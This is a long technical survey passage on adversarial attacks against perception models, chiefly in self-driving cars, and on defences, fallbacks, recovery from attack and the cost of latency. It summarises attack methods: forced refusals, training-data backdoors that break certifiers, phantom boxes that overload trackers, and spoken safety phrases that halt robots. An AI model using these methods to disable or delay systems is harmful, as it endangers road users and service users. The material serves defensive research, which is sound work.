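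Combining models can recover some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a RobustBench model, deterministically mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. It scores 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.7% under attack, while the most robust single network scores 93.7% and 73.7%. MixedNUTS therefore makes about a quarter fewer errors on clean images but is four points less accurate under attack. The system also has to run both networks on every frame.

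### What each defence costs while running

The table compares the extra work per image. Entries marked "estimate" are the number of model runs multiplied by 0.36 milliseconds, the time CLIP took per image on an RTX 4090, a fast desktop graphics processor. A larger model or a car's own computer could be much slower, and processing many copies at once could be faster. The measured times come from different computers, so small differences between rows mean little.

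| Defence | Extra work per image | Extra time | Hardware or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | None | Any |
| Random ensemble, one model picked | None | None, if all models are in memory | Any |
| MixedNUTS | One more network | Depends on the network | Any |
| CLIPure, fastest version | A few adjustments to the features | 0.05 ms | RTX 4090 |
| Local gradient smoothing | One pass over the image | 10.7 ms | Driving simulation |
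| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 36 to 666 model runs | 13 to 240 ms (estimate) | RTX 4090 |
| Randomised smoothing, 100 copies | 100 model runs | 36 ms (estimate) | RTX 4090 |
| Randomised smoothing, 100,000 copies | 100,000 model runs | 36 s (estimate) | RTX 4090 |
| Blurring and 15 denoising steps, ImageNet | 15 runs of a diffusion model | 1.1 s | RTX 3090 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Many runs of a diffusion model | 0.6 s; 2.2 s | RTX 3090; RTX 4090 |
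| DiffPure, ImageNet | Many runs of a diffusion model | 13.3 s | RTX 3090 |
| Slowest guided diffusion method, ImageNet | Many runs, with gradients at each step | 146 s | RTX 3090 |

Dai and colleagues measured the RTX 3090 times, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured DiffPure and CLIPure on the RTX 4090. DiffPure took longer on the newer processor, so the two groups must have used different settings or software. Image size matters even more, as DiffPure took about 22 times as long on ImageNet images as on the tiny CIFAR-10 ones. A car's camera usually produces images larger than either.

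Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, compare such delays with the timing of a driving system that processes 20 frames a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. In their simulation, local gradient smoothing added an average of 10.7 milliseconds per frame, about a fifth of that interval. They put diffusion purification at about 200 milliseconds per frame, four times the interval, and ruled it out for real-time driving. They did not measure that figure themselves, and the times in the table suggest that it is too low for DiffPure on ordinary hardware. Running more processors in parallel could keep up with the stream of frames, but each cleaned frame would still arrive 200 milliseconds late. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.8 metres in that time.

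Local gradient smoothing ran within the time limit but did not reliably stop Sun and colleagues' attack, which diverts a car from its route. The attack succeeded on 13 of 14 simulated routes without the defence and on 9 of 14 with it. In four of the five cases where the attack failed against the defence, the car still followed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route. Smoothing raised no alarm on any of these drives, because it only alters the image and passes it on.

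## What can a system do after it flags an input?

After a system flags an input, it can correct the input and answer anyway, estimate the missing reading from earlier ones, switch to a backup, hand control to a person, or stop safely. Control software has steered simulated drones, vehicles and a chemical reactor back to normal after attacks on their sensors, in one case within 60 milliseconds. These methods work only if the alarm comes early enough, and only for quantities that a physical model can predict, such as speed and height. Working out the label of a flagged road sign requires a different method, such as correcting the image, but in tests of one such defence most of the corrected labels were wrong.

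### Five fallbacks

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and can first recognise the stop sign 60 metres before the junction. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop, so it must start braking within about 2.6 seconds of recognising the sign.

Correcting the image interrupts service the least, because the planner still gets a label. If the label is right, the car needs no extra time. This approach depends on the correction undoing whatever this attacker did.

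Extrapolation uses recent outputs in place of the flagged one. A car that knew its speed and position a moment ago can estimate them now from a model of its own motion and the commands it has sent since. The estimate gets worse with every step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, show that after k steps the error is at most

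ε · ( 1 + |A| + |A|² + … + |A|^(k−1) )

Here ε is the largest error the model makes in one step, not the attacker's budget, and |A| is the largest factor by which an existing error can grow in one step. Suppose ε is 1 centimetre and a step lasts 20 milliseconds. After one second, or 50 steps, the error is at most 50 centimetres if |A| is 1, but the limit rises to 11.6 metres if |A| is 1.1. Extrapolation may therefore remain usable for a fraction of a second or several seconds, depending on the system, provided the earlier readings were genuine.

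A system can sometimes ignore a short gap in its labels. *REPOSE* (2026) builds on research into "weakly-hard" systems, which can miss a limited number of deadlines in a given period and stay safe. A planner could similarly tolerate a single ⊥ by keeping the last label. But a sign with stickers may produce ⊥ in every frame from the moment it comes into view, leaving the planner no earlier label to keep.

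The car could also switch to another source, such as a digital map, which may record a stop sign at this junction. A backup works only while it stays accurate and the attack doesn't affect it too.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. The complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. In a car, the backup might only keep the lane, hold a distance from the vehicle ahead and slow down. It could do this for a long time, but it also needs accurate sensor readings, so Simplex alone isn't enough to defend against a sensor attack.

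Handing over to a person works only if someone is present, alert and able to understand the situation. A driver may need longer than the 2.6 seconds available here, and the system has to keep the car safe until the driver takes over. A doctor who takes over reading a scan usually has more time.

The last option is a safe stop. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) gives a car parked on the shoulder as an example of a "target state", a physical state that meets conditions set in advance. A parked car can wait indefinitely, but to get there it needs working brakes and steering, and enough trustworthy sensing to avoid other traffic. If the flagged sign is a stop sign, stopping is right anyway, but stopping in a motorway lane for every flagged sign would be dangerous.

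### The detection deadline

Every fallback needs an alarm that comes early enough. Researchers who study cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, use the term "detection deadline" for the time left before the physical state could become unsafe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate it while the system runs:

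1. Start from the most recent state that the system still trusts.
2. Work out every state the machine could be in one step later, given any command its controller can issue and any noise within stated limits.
3. Repeat this until the possible states include an unsafe one. The deadline is the step before.

One experiment used a small radio-controlled car that measured its speed 20 times a second. The car was travelling at 4 metres per second, and any speed from 2 to 10 counted as safe. In a model of the car, it keeps about 84% of its speed from one step to the next, and full power adds 2.3 metres per second at each step. With no power, the speed would fall to 2.02 after four steps and 1.71 after five. At full power, it would rise to 9.3 after four steps and 10.2 after five. The speed could leave the safe range at the fifth step in either direction, so the deadline, ignoring noise, is four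 steps, or 0.2 seconds.

One detector compares each reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the average difference over a recent window exceeds a threshold. A long window averages out noise but reacts slowly, so the detector shortens its window when the deadline is close. When researchers added 2.5 metres per second to a car's speed readings, it raised an alarm at the first step. A detector with a fixed window of 30 steps raised an alarm only after the car had left the safe range.

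They also ran 1,500 simulations, covering five systems and three kinds of attack. The adaptive detector missed the deadline in 96 of them, and the fixed one missed it in 1,132. But the adaptive detector raised more false alarms, exceeding the acceptable rate in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed one.

### Steering back without trustworthy sensors

Most research on such attacks stops at the alarm. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that, according to a study of 32 surveys of the field, only eight described any response to a detected attack. Their own method assumes the worst case, in which every sensor is compromised, and steers the machine by calculation alone:

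1. In normal operation, the system stores recent states and commands. It trusts a stored state only when that state is older than the time a detector might take to notice an attack.
2. After an alarm, it starts from the last trusted state and applies the commands it has sent since. This gives a range of states that the machine may now be in.
3. It runs the model further ahead to find how many steps remain before the machine might become unsafe. This number, D, is the deadline for recovery.
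4. It searches for D commands that bring the machine into a target range by the deadline without passing through an unsafe state.
5. It sends those commands in place of the ordinary controller's.

The model has the form

x_{k+1} = A·x_k + B·u_{k+1}

where x is the machine's state, u is the command, and A and B are fixed matrices. Because the model is linear, the search in the fourth step is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers can solve quickly. To allow for the model's errors, the system narrows the safe and target ranges by the largest error that could build up before the deadline. Any commands that work for the narrower ranges then also work on the real machine, provided that the model's error never exceeds ε per step.

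One test used a simulated vehicle that turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. The controller aimed for a difference of 1 metre per second. The attacker made the readings 1.5 metres per second too low, so the controller pushed the true difference up towards the safe limit of 2.75. The alarm came 1.6 seconds after the attack began, which left three steps of 20 milliseconds to recover. The method calculated its commands in 0.74 milliseconds and brought the difference back to between 0.8 and 1.2 in time. An earlier method, which fed estimated readings to the ordinary controller, did not bring it back in time.

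The attacks altered, delayed or replayed the sensor data. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Simulated system | State variables | Time left for recovery | Time to calculate the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning vehicle | 1 | 60 to 100 ms | 0.7 to 0.9 ms |
| Electrical circuit | 2 | 160 to 360 ms | 1.1 to 2.5 ms |
| Position of an electric motor | 3 | 1.1 to 2.0 s | 1.8 to 3.8 ms |
| Pitch of an aircraft | 3 | 340 to 420 ms | 2.7 to 4.2 ms |
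| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 280 to 400 ms | 6.1 to 11.0 ms |

The method recovered the system in all 15 cases. But the researchers set the time of each alarm and gave the method the attack's start time as an input, so the tests don't show how it would work with a real detector. The method also doesn't guarantee that suitable commands exist. If the machine is already at the edge of the unsafe range when the alarm comes, recovery fails.

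This kind of recovery is of limited use for the stop sign, because a model of the car's motion can predict where the car will be in half a second but not what the next sign will show. It could help the car hold its lane or come to a controlled halt after an attack on its speed or position sensors, but the planner would still need the sign's label from another source.

### Recovery methods since 2020

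*Real-Time Data-Predictive Attack-Recovery for Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to systems that a single linear model describes poorly. The method updates the linear model as the state changes and keeps using any sensors the attack has not affected. It also checks each plan against the full nonlinear model before acting on it. If the plan fails that check, a separate fail-safe method takes over.

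In one test, the thermometer of a simulated chemical reactor read 30 degrees too low, so the controller overheated the reactor. Without recovery, the temperature left the safe range. The new method brought it back to within one degree of normal, while the 2020 method and one based on estimated readings both missed the target. When the alarm delay was varied between 0.5, 1 and 1.4 seconds, the method based on estimated readings succeeded only at the shortest delay, while the new method succeeded at all three. However, the new method relied on a separate diagnosis of which sensors the attacker had compromised.

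An alarm can meet the detection deadline and still come too late for recovery. If a vehicle could leave its lane in 20 steps and needs eight to steer back, an alarm at step 15 leaves too little time. In *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues adjust the detector to the time recovery needs. At every step, their system checks whether it could still recover if the alarm came one, two or three steps later. If not, it lowers the alarm threshold. If there is time to spare, it raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

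In 900 simulated runs, the new detector always left enough time to guarantee a recovery. Two conventional detectors failed to do so in 37% to 95% of runs, depending on the system and the attack. The new detector also had the lowest false positive rate in seven of the nine test settings, at between 1.2% and 8.3% overall. However, for a group of vehicles driving in formation, doubling the noise and halving the target range raised its false positive rate from 0.6% to 53%.

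Xu and colleagues also tested a small four-wheeled vehicle on a circular track. The vehicle recovered from the attack when it used their detector. When a conventional detector raised the alarm, the vehicle was still on the track, but it hit an obstacle while trying to recover. Their method estimates the true state by looking for the explanation that involves the fewest false readings, so it assumes that the attacker compromises as few sensors as possible.

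Working out a system's true state when some sensor readings are false can take too long for real-time control. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents a faster way to calculate safe commands, but only for linear systems.

### Detecting an attack, then correcting the image

To recover the correct label, a system can try to repair the flagged image. *DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022) does this for models whose training data is unavailable, for example because it is private. A detector checks each image. Images that pass go straight to the classifier, and flagged ones go through a correction step first.

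Like feature squeezing, the correction removes fine detail. The right amount varies from image to image, so the system tries up to eight levels of detail, starting with the coarsest. At each level, it scores how closely the filtered image resembles the flagged one. It also runs the classifier on the filtered image ten times, with random parts of the classifier switched off, and counts how often the result matches the flagged image's label, which is probably the attacker's. It adds detail until the share of matching labels reaches the similarity score, then uses the last level before that point.

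On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 91.4% of the images attacked with AutoAttack and almost no clean ones. Accuracy rose from 0% to 37.4% on attacked images and fell from 93.07% to 93.05% on clean images. The table compares these results with those of the detector alone, which would return ⊥ for every flagged image.

| Result for 100 attacked images | No defence | Detect and reject | Detect and correct |
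|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Wrong label | 100 | 9 | 63 |
| No answer | 0 | 91 | 0 |

Correction turned 37 refusals into right answers and 54 into wrong ones. By Chow's rule, answering is better only if a refusal is more than about 59% as bad as an error. In the earlier example, an emergency stop was 5% as bad as an error, so that car should refuse. A designer could also send the planner both the corrected label and the alarm, so that it treats the label as a guess.

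These figures are probably optimistic, because the attacks targeted the undefended classifier and the researchers had adapted the detector to an unlabelled mixture of clean and attacked test images. An attacker who knew about the correction could change the coarse detail that it preserves, and a sticker already does this. The correction can take 80 runs of the classifier, or about 29 milliseconds at the 0.36 milliseconds per run used in earlier estimates. *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023) later added a "soft detection" scheme for images the detector is unsure about, instead of forcing a yes-or-no decision.

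### Classifiers trained to refuse

A single model can also learn both to answer and to refuse. In confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced in 2020, the designer attacks the training images as usual but doesn't ask the model to label them all with confidence. For an image altered by δ, the model learns to output

λ · (the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class), where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ

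and ε is again the attacker's budget. The exponent ρ sets how quickly confidence should fall as the change grows. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the model's confidence in the correct label should be 100% for a clean image, 41% for a change of a tenth of the budget and 10%, no better than a guess, for half the budget. In use, the system returns ⊥ whenever confidence is below a threshold.

Stutz and colleagues' model can learn that large changes in general call for low confidence, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches a model nothing about changes larger than ε. They trained it only on changes measured in the ∞-norm, but rejecting low-confidence inputs also helped against larger changes and changes measured in other norms. The model was more accurate on clean images than one with ordinary adversarial training. However, an attacker who only wants the system to reject an input may need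 just a small change.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct if an attacker can make the model confidently wrong. Rectified rejection, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a second output that estimates how far to trust that confidence. Suppose the model sees a stop sign but gives "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" only 0.2. The second output should then be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and multiplying the confidence by it reduces the confidence from 0.7 to 0.2. If "Speed Limit 45" were correct, the second output should be 1, which would leave the confidence at 0.7.

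The system rejects an image if either the original or the corrected confidence is 0.5 or less. If the second output were perfect, the corrected confidence would equal the probability the model gives the correct label. The rule would then reject every misclassified image, because when a wrong label has more than half the probability, the correct one has less than half. In practice, the model has to estimate the second output without seeing the correct label at run time, and an attacker can try to mislead both outputs. Pang and colleagues reported that adding the second output improved robustness with several kinds of adversarial training and needed little extra computation.

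Both methods leave open how much a refusal should count against the model. Tramèr's robust risk with detection does not penalise a model for rejecting an altered image, however small the change, so a model could refuse a stop sign with a speck of dirt on it without penalty. Stratified rejection, which Jiefeng Chen, Raghuram and colleagues studied in 2023, penalises a refusal more when the change is smaller.

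In the earlier example of 100 stop signs, the robust risk was 28% if refusals didn't count as errors and 100% if every refusal did. Suppose the attacker can force refusals on the other 72 signs only with changes of at least half the budget, and refusing a change of that size counts as half an error. The total loss is then 28 + 36 = 64 per 100 signs.

To reduce this loss, Chen and colleagues combined an adversarially trained classifier with a search around each input. The system returns ⊥ if it finds a nearby image with a different label, much like the detector in the converse of Tramèr's theorem. This reduced the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. The search requires several extra model passes per image.

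### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples.

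A detector with no planned response would therefore probably be inadequate in a system that needs to respond to attacks. But the article sets no minimum robust accuracy, maximum false positive rate or time limit for recovery, and it doesn't explicitly require a system to keep answering correctly under attack.

These requirements do not apply yet because the EU amended the Act in 2026 to delay them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the new date for stand-alone systems in the Act's eight listed high-risk areas is 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment mainly postponed deadlines and made few substantive changes.

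Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Under the Act as published in 2024, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

### Stopping, or carrying on

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can respond to a fault by stopping, and fail-operational if it has to keep working despite the fault. A door with face recognition can be fail-safe against intruders because it stays shut. Li, Wang and Zhang observe in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that the common response to an attack is to crash the program, which is unacceptable when a late computation can cause physical harm. A quadrotor falls if it switches off its motors, so it has to keep flying at least until it lands.

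A car falls between these cases. It can stop, but at the braking rate assumed above, stopping takes 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, and 9 seconds and 163 metres from 130 km/h. Reaching a safe place to stop may take much longer. Until then the car has to be fail-operational, which means it keeps enough sensing and control to steer and brake while the alarm is on.

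## Can an attacker turn the defence into a way to stop the system?

Yes, an attacker can provoke alarms or excessive caution until the system refuses to act, or add so much computation that correct answers arrive too late. Some defences make this easier. Tiny changes could make one classifier refuse almost any image. A defence for cars that share sensor data restored much of their accuracy but made an already slow system almost ten times slower. Limiting the work each stage accepts can keep a system on time, but its output may still be useless.

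### Forced refusals and false alarms

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which teaches a model to reject altered images, can make rejections very easy to force. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested such a model on handwritten digits, allowing attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection, which treats every rejected attack as harmless, was 75.50%. But for 99.30% of the test images, an attacker could force a rejection by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, a twentieth of the limit.

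Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve. For each fraction α between 0 and 1, it gives the share of images that the model labels correctly under every change up to αε and never mislabels under any change up to ε. At α = 0 this is robust accuracy with detection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy. The model's curve starts at 75.5% and falls below 1% by α = 0.05.

Forced alarms can also waste the time of the people who check them. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a website where a classifier labels each post, a detector looks for tampering, and a moderator reads every post the detector flags. The attack finds the word that most affects the classifier's answer and uses a language model to suggest words to insert next to it. It keeps a suggestion that triggers the detector but leaves the classifier's label correct. The attacker needs the confidence scores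 of the classifier and the detector, but not their inner workings.

Rusert tried this on news stories and film reviews. On average, the accuracy of three detectors fell by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points, and the highest false positive rate was about 80%. The classifiers became slightly more accurate, because the attack discards any word that would cause a mistake. In a small test, three people judged whether an attack was taking place. They agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 87% of untouched texts.

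These alarms are false only in a limited sense, since someone did tamper with the text. But the label was already right, so the moderator who checked it had nothing to correct.

One remedy is to ignore an alarm when the classifier is very confident. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, one detector's accuracy on the altered news stories rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while the share of ordinary attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. An attacker who knew this rule could try to make the classifier very confident in a wrong label, and the system would then ignore a genuine alarm.

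Safety rules in robots have a similar weakness. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on availability, describes one that feeds a short phrase that sounds like a safety warning into a robot's audio channel. The robot stopped in up to 98.3% of attempts.

### Overloading the fallback

A refusal passes work to the fallback, which may have much less capacity than the model. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write the average cost per input as

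c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

where a is the share of inputs the model rejects. Suppose an app store receives 10,000 updates a day and a human reviewer needs ten minutes for each one that the malware detector rejects. At a = 2%, the reviewers have about 33 hours of work a day. At a = 60% they have 1,000 hours, and honest developers cannot release their updates.

A simpler, more robust model can serve as a cheaper fallback, but an attacker can lower accuracy by causing more inputs to be sent to it. If the main model is right 98% of the time and the fallback 80%, raising the share of inputs sent to the fallback from 2% to 60% lowers overall accuracy from 97.6% to 87.2%.

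Lorenz and colleagues attacked systems that return ⊥ whenever they cannot prove that a small change to the input would leave the label the same. They used a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. To plant it, they added 1% extra training images, each with a small white square in the corner and a random label. The model never learned a stable answer for images with the square, so the proof usually failed on them.

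In one test on digits, the system certified about 97% of ordinary images against changes of up to 0.02, whether or not the model had been attacked. On images with the square that acts as the trigger, the attack cut the certified share from 97.2% to 33.8%. The largest drop in any of the tests was 95 percentage points. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, routine testing would probably miss the backdoor. But the attacker has to tamper with the training data or supply the model, which is much harder than putting a sticker on a sign.

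### Stopping a car with cardboard boxes

A planner can fail to move the car even when every camera and model is working correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such failures in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Their testing program, PlanFuzz, moves ordinary objects around a simulated scene and searches for arrangements that make the planner abandon a manoeuvre it should complete. The objects must stay out of the car's path, because stopping for a box in the middle of the lane would be correct.

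PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Eight could prevent the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

Autoware's planner, for example, kept 1.2 metres between the car and any object beside it, so a car 2 metres wide needed a gap of 2 + 2 × 1.2 = 4.4 metres. Two cardboard boxes standing more than 80 centimetres outside a 2.7-metre lane could therefore block the car. In a simulation of this attack, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand between a box and a rubbish bin. When they gave the recorded sensor data to the planner, it output a stop decision for every frame.

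Apollo had another flaw at four-way stops, where it waits for the vehicles and bicycles that arrived first. It counted any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as waiting. Two bicycles parked at the roadside therefore kept the car at an empty junction permanently, and reading the stop sign perfectly would not have prevented this.

Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The other eight came from cautious margins or cautious guesses about what other road users would do. These are hard to fix because smaller margins could cause collisions. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink at low speed but did not design or test any.

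They tested only open-source software, so it is unclear how many cars in commercial service have similar flaws. They do cite a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck beside traffic cones for more than ten minutes. It called remote operators twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually came. The cause was never officially explained, but the case shows that human help can be a slow fallback.

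### How phantom objects slow a system down

The second kind of attack gives a system more work than it can finish in time. A model that finds objects in a camera frame first proposes many overlapping boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping the most confident box, deleting others that overlap it heavily, and repeating with the boxes that remain. In the worst case, NMS compares every pair of boxes, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000.

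A latency attack alters the image so that the model proposes thousands of phantom boxes. Small, scattered boxes work best because they rarely overlap, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) can delete few of them. A real stop sign may keep its box and correct label, so the planner still receives "stop", but perhaps after the deadline. A monitor that checks only labels would not detect the delay.

Attacks that cause the largest delays tend to be harder to disguise. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an attack called Groundswell, which raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the total processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. At that setting, the model found only 18% of the objects it had originally detected. At a weaker setting, it still found 64% of them, and processing took 24.0 milliseconds.

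Attacks on NMS may be less practical than they first appeared. The survey reports that Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four of these attacks and found that they did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same detection model. The researchers also calculated that NMS on a graphics processor would take less than 100 milliseconds for any number of boxes an attack could produce. On a general-purpose processor, NMS could take two seconds for one older model.

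The next stage, the tracker, is easier to overload. It links boxes from frame to frame by comparing each new box with each existing track, and it keeps unmatched tracks for a while in case the object reappears. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pedestrians, for which the tracker makes about 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons per frame. If the system passes on at most five boxes per frame and keeps unmatched tracks for four frames, an attacker who adds phantoms can raise the number of tracks to 20. The tracker then has to make 20 × 5 = 100 comparisons per frame, although no frame exceeds the five-box limit.

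An attack called SlowTrack exploits this build-up. According to the survey, the attack made the tracking stage 454 times slower on average and the whole camera pipeline 28 times slower. In simulated driving, about 95% of the attacked cars crashed, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

### A defence that multiplies the delay

Attackers can also create phantom boxes in systems that let cars share sensor data. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls one of the cars and sends the others data that makes their systems produce phantom boxes. Each message arrives after a short delay, so the attack predicts how the victim's view will have shifted by then.

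The attack raised the average time per frame for a model called AttFusion from 0.039 to 2.98 seconds on the test vehicle's computer. The attack counted as successful if a frame took more than 1.5 seconds, and 99.6% of frames did. On a much faster graphics processor, the RTX 4090, the average was 1.29 seconds and 1.1% of frames passed that limit.

Wang and colleagues then added ROBOSAC, a defence that looks for dishonest cars by repeatedly running the perception system and searching for a consensus. The table shows the results on the RTX 4090. Accuracy is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, and slowdown is the extra time divided by the normal time.

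| Perception model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with ROBOSAC | Slowdown under attack | Slowdown with ROBOSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0 | 0.71 | 81.1 | 777.8 |
| CoAlign | 0 | 0.72 | 86.9 | 785.5 |
| V2VAM | 0 | 0.77 | 23.5 | 221.4 |
| Where2comm | 0 | 0.74 | 48.3 | 451.9 |

ROBOSAC found the objects again, but it repeatedly ran the pipeline that the attack had already slowed. For AttFusion, which normally needs about 18 milliseconds per frame, the slowdown implies a wait of more than ten seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in ten seconds. ROBOSAC still succeeds by the usual measure of robust accuracy, which does not include response time.

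Adversarial training did not help either. Most of the retrained models stopped detecting anything, and an attack could still slow the one that worked by a factor of 18.7. Limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS reduced the delay, but slowdowns of up to 20 times were still possible, and a strict limit could also discard real objects.

### When a slow model becomes a failed system

A large slowdown in one stage may be harmless if that stage normally takes little time. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives a simple formula for stages that run one after another. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time T and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole pipeline becomes 1 + f(A − 1) times slower. It misses a deadline D only if

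A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

A pipeline that needs 40 milliseconds per frame, including 3.3 for tracking, and has a deadline of 50 has an f of about 0.08 and a D/T of 1.25. It misses its deadline only if tracking becomes more than about four times slower. If tracking took half the total time, a slowdown of more than 1.5 times would be enough.

The survey identifies six conditions that determine whether a slow model makes the system fail. The first two determine whether a single frame is late.

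| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The slowed stage takes a large share of the total time | SlowTrack made tracking 454 times slower but the whole pipeline only 28 times slower |
| The attack can add more delay than the deadline allows | An attack called TrackFlood caused no misses of a 33 ms deadline at a budget of 8/255, but every frame was late in a test at 32/255 |
| No existing cap or timeout cuts the work short | Where one does, the system may lose data instead; one pipeline had to choose between very low throughput and discarding 96.7% of its data |
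| Work builds up from one input to the next | SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 |
| Other users share the same computer | An attack that roughly doubled demand on a cloud service near capacity made the 99th-percentile delay for honest users 2.3 to 12.8 times as long |
| A late result causes harm | A late detection may lead to a crash, or only to a lost journey if the car stops safely |

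Few papers on these attacks report the figures needed to check these conditions, so a claimed tenfold slowdown of a model is little help in judging the danger to a particular car.

### Limiting the work that enters a stage

One general defence is a work budget, a fixed limit on how many items a stage may process. The survey distinguishes an admission cap, which limits what enters a stage, from an emission cap, which limits what leaves it. Only an admission cap reliably limits the stage's own work.

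In a common version of the YOLO object detection software, the NMS step processes all the candidate boxes it receives and only then cuts the output to 300. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered that limit to 10, the number of boxes left under four attacks fell from 152–300 to 6–8, but NMS still processed every candidate. To save that work, the software would have to discard the less confident candidates before NMS begins.

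The output limit protects the tracker from a flood of boxes in a single frame, but it doesn't stop phantom tracks from building up over many frames. The SlowTrack attack still works when the system keeps at most 500 boxes per frame. In a language model, a cap on output is largely a cap on computation too, since each word or part of a word the model writes takes one more step of computation.

A cap doesn't have to recognise an attack, so the attacker has no detector to fool. But it also affects legitimate inputs that exceed the limit. A limit of ten boxes, for instance, would be too low for a busy street. In the attack on the cloud service, an overall cap on requests from unverified users cut the 99th-percentile delay from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the service then refused 52.1% of legitimate unverified requests, up from 2.8%. An attacker may also stay just below the cap at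 every stage and still make the whole pipeline late.

### TrackShield

TrackShield applies admission caps inside the tracker, where SlowTrack's phantom tracks accumulate. For each frame, it works as follows:

1. Before each of the tracker's three matching rounds, it limits the number of tracks and boxes that may enter. This cap is always on. Gu and colleagues set it just above the 99th percentile of the counts in normal video, which allowed at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 comparisons per frame.
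2. It calculates an anomaly score from six quantities: the number of tracks, the change in that number, the number of unmatched boxes, the number of tracks times the number of boxes, and the shares of tracks and of boxes that found a match. The score rises when the counts are unusually high for the scene or the matching shares unusually low.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the tracker may start at most 15 new tracks in that frame.
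4. If the score has exceeded the threshold in at least three of the last five frames, TrackShield also deletes suspicious tracks. A track is suspicious if it meets two of three criteria: it is less than three frames old, it has had fewer than two matches since it started, or its confidence is below 0.3.

Gu and colleagues tested it on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The pipeline finished 99% of frames within the 99th-percentile time shown in the table.

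| Test | Average tracking time | 99th-percentile pipeline time | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
| Attack, steps 2 to 4 only | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, step 1 only | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

The cap in step 1 accounts for most of the improvement, but most frames are still late without the deletions. Tracks that the cap keeps out of a matching round stay in memory, and the tracker has to keep updating them. With the cap alone, the tracker held an average of 490 tracks. The full defence reduced this to 1.8, far below the normal 20.5.

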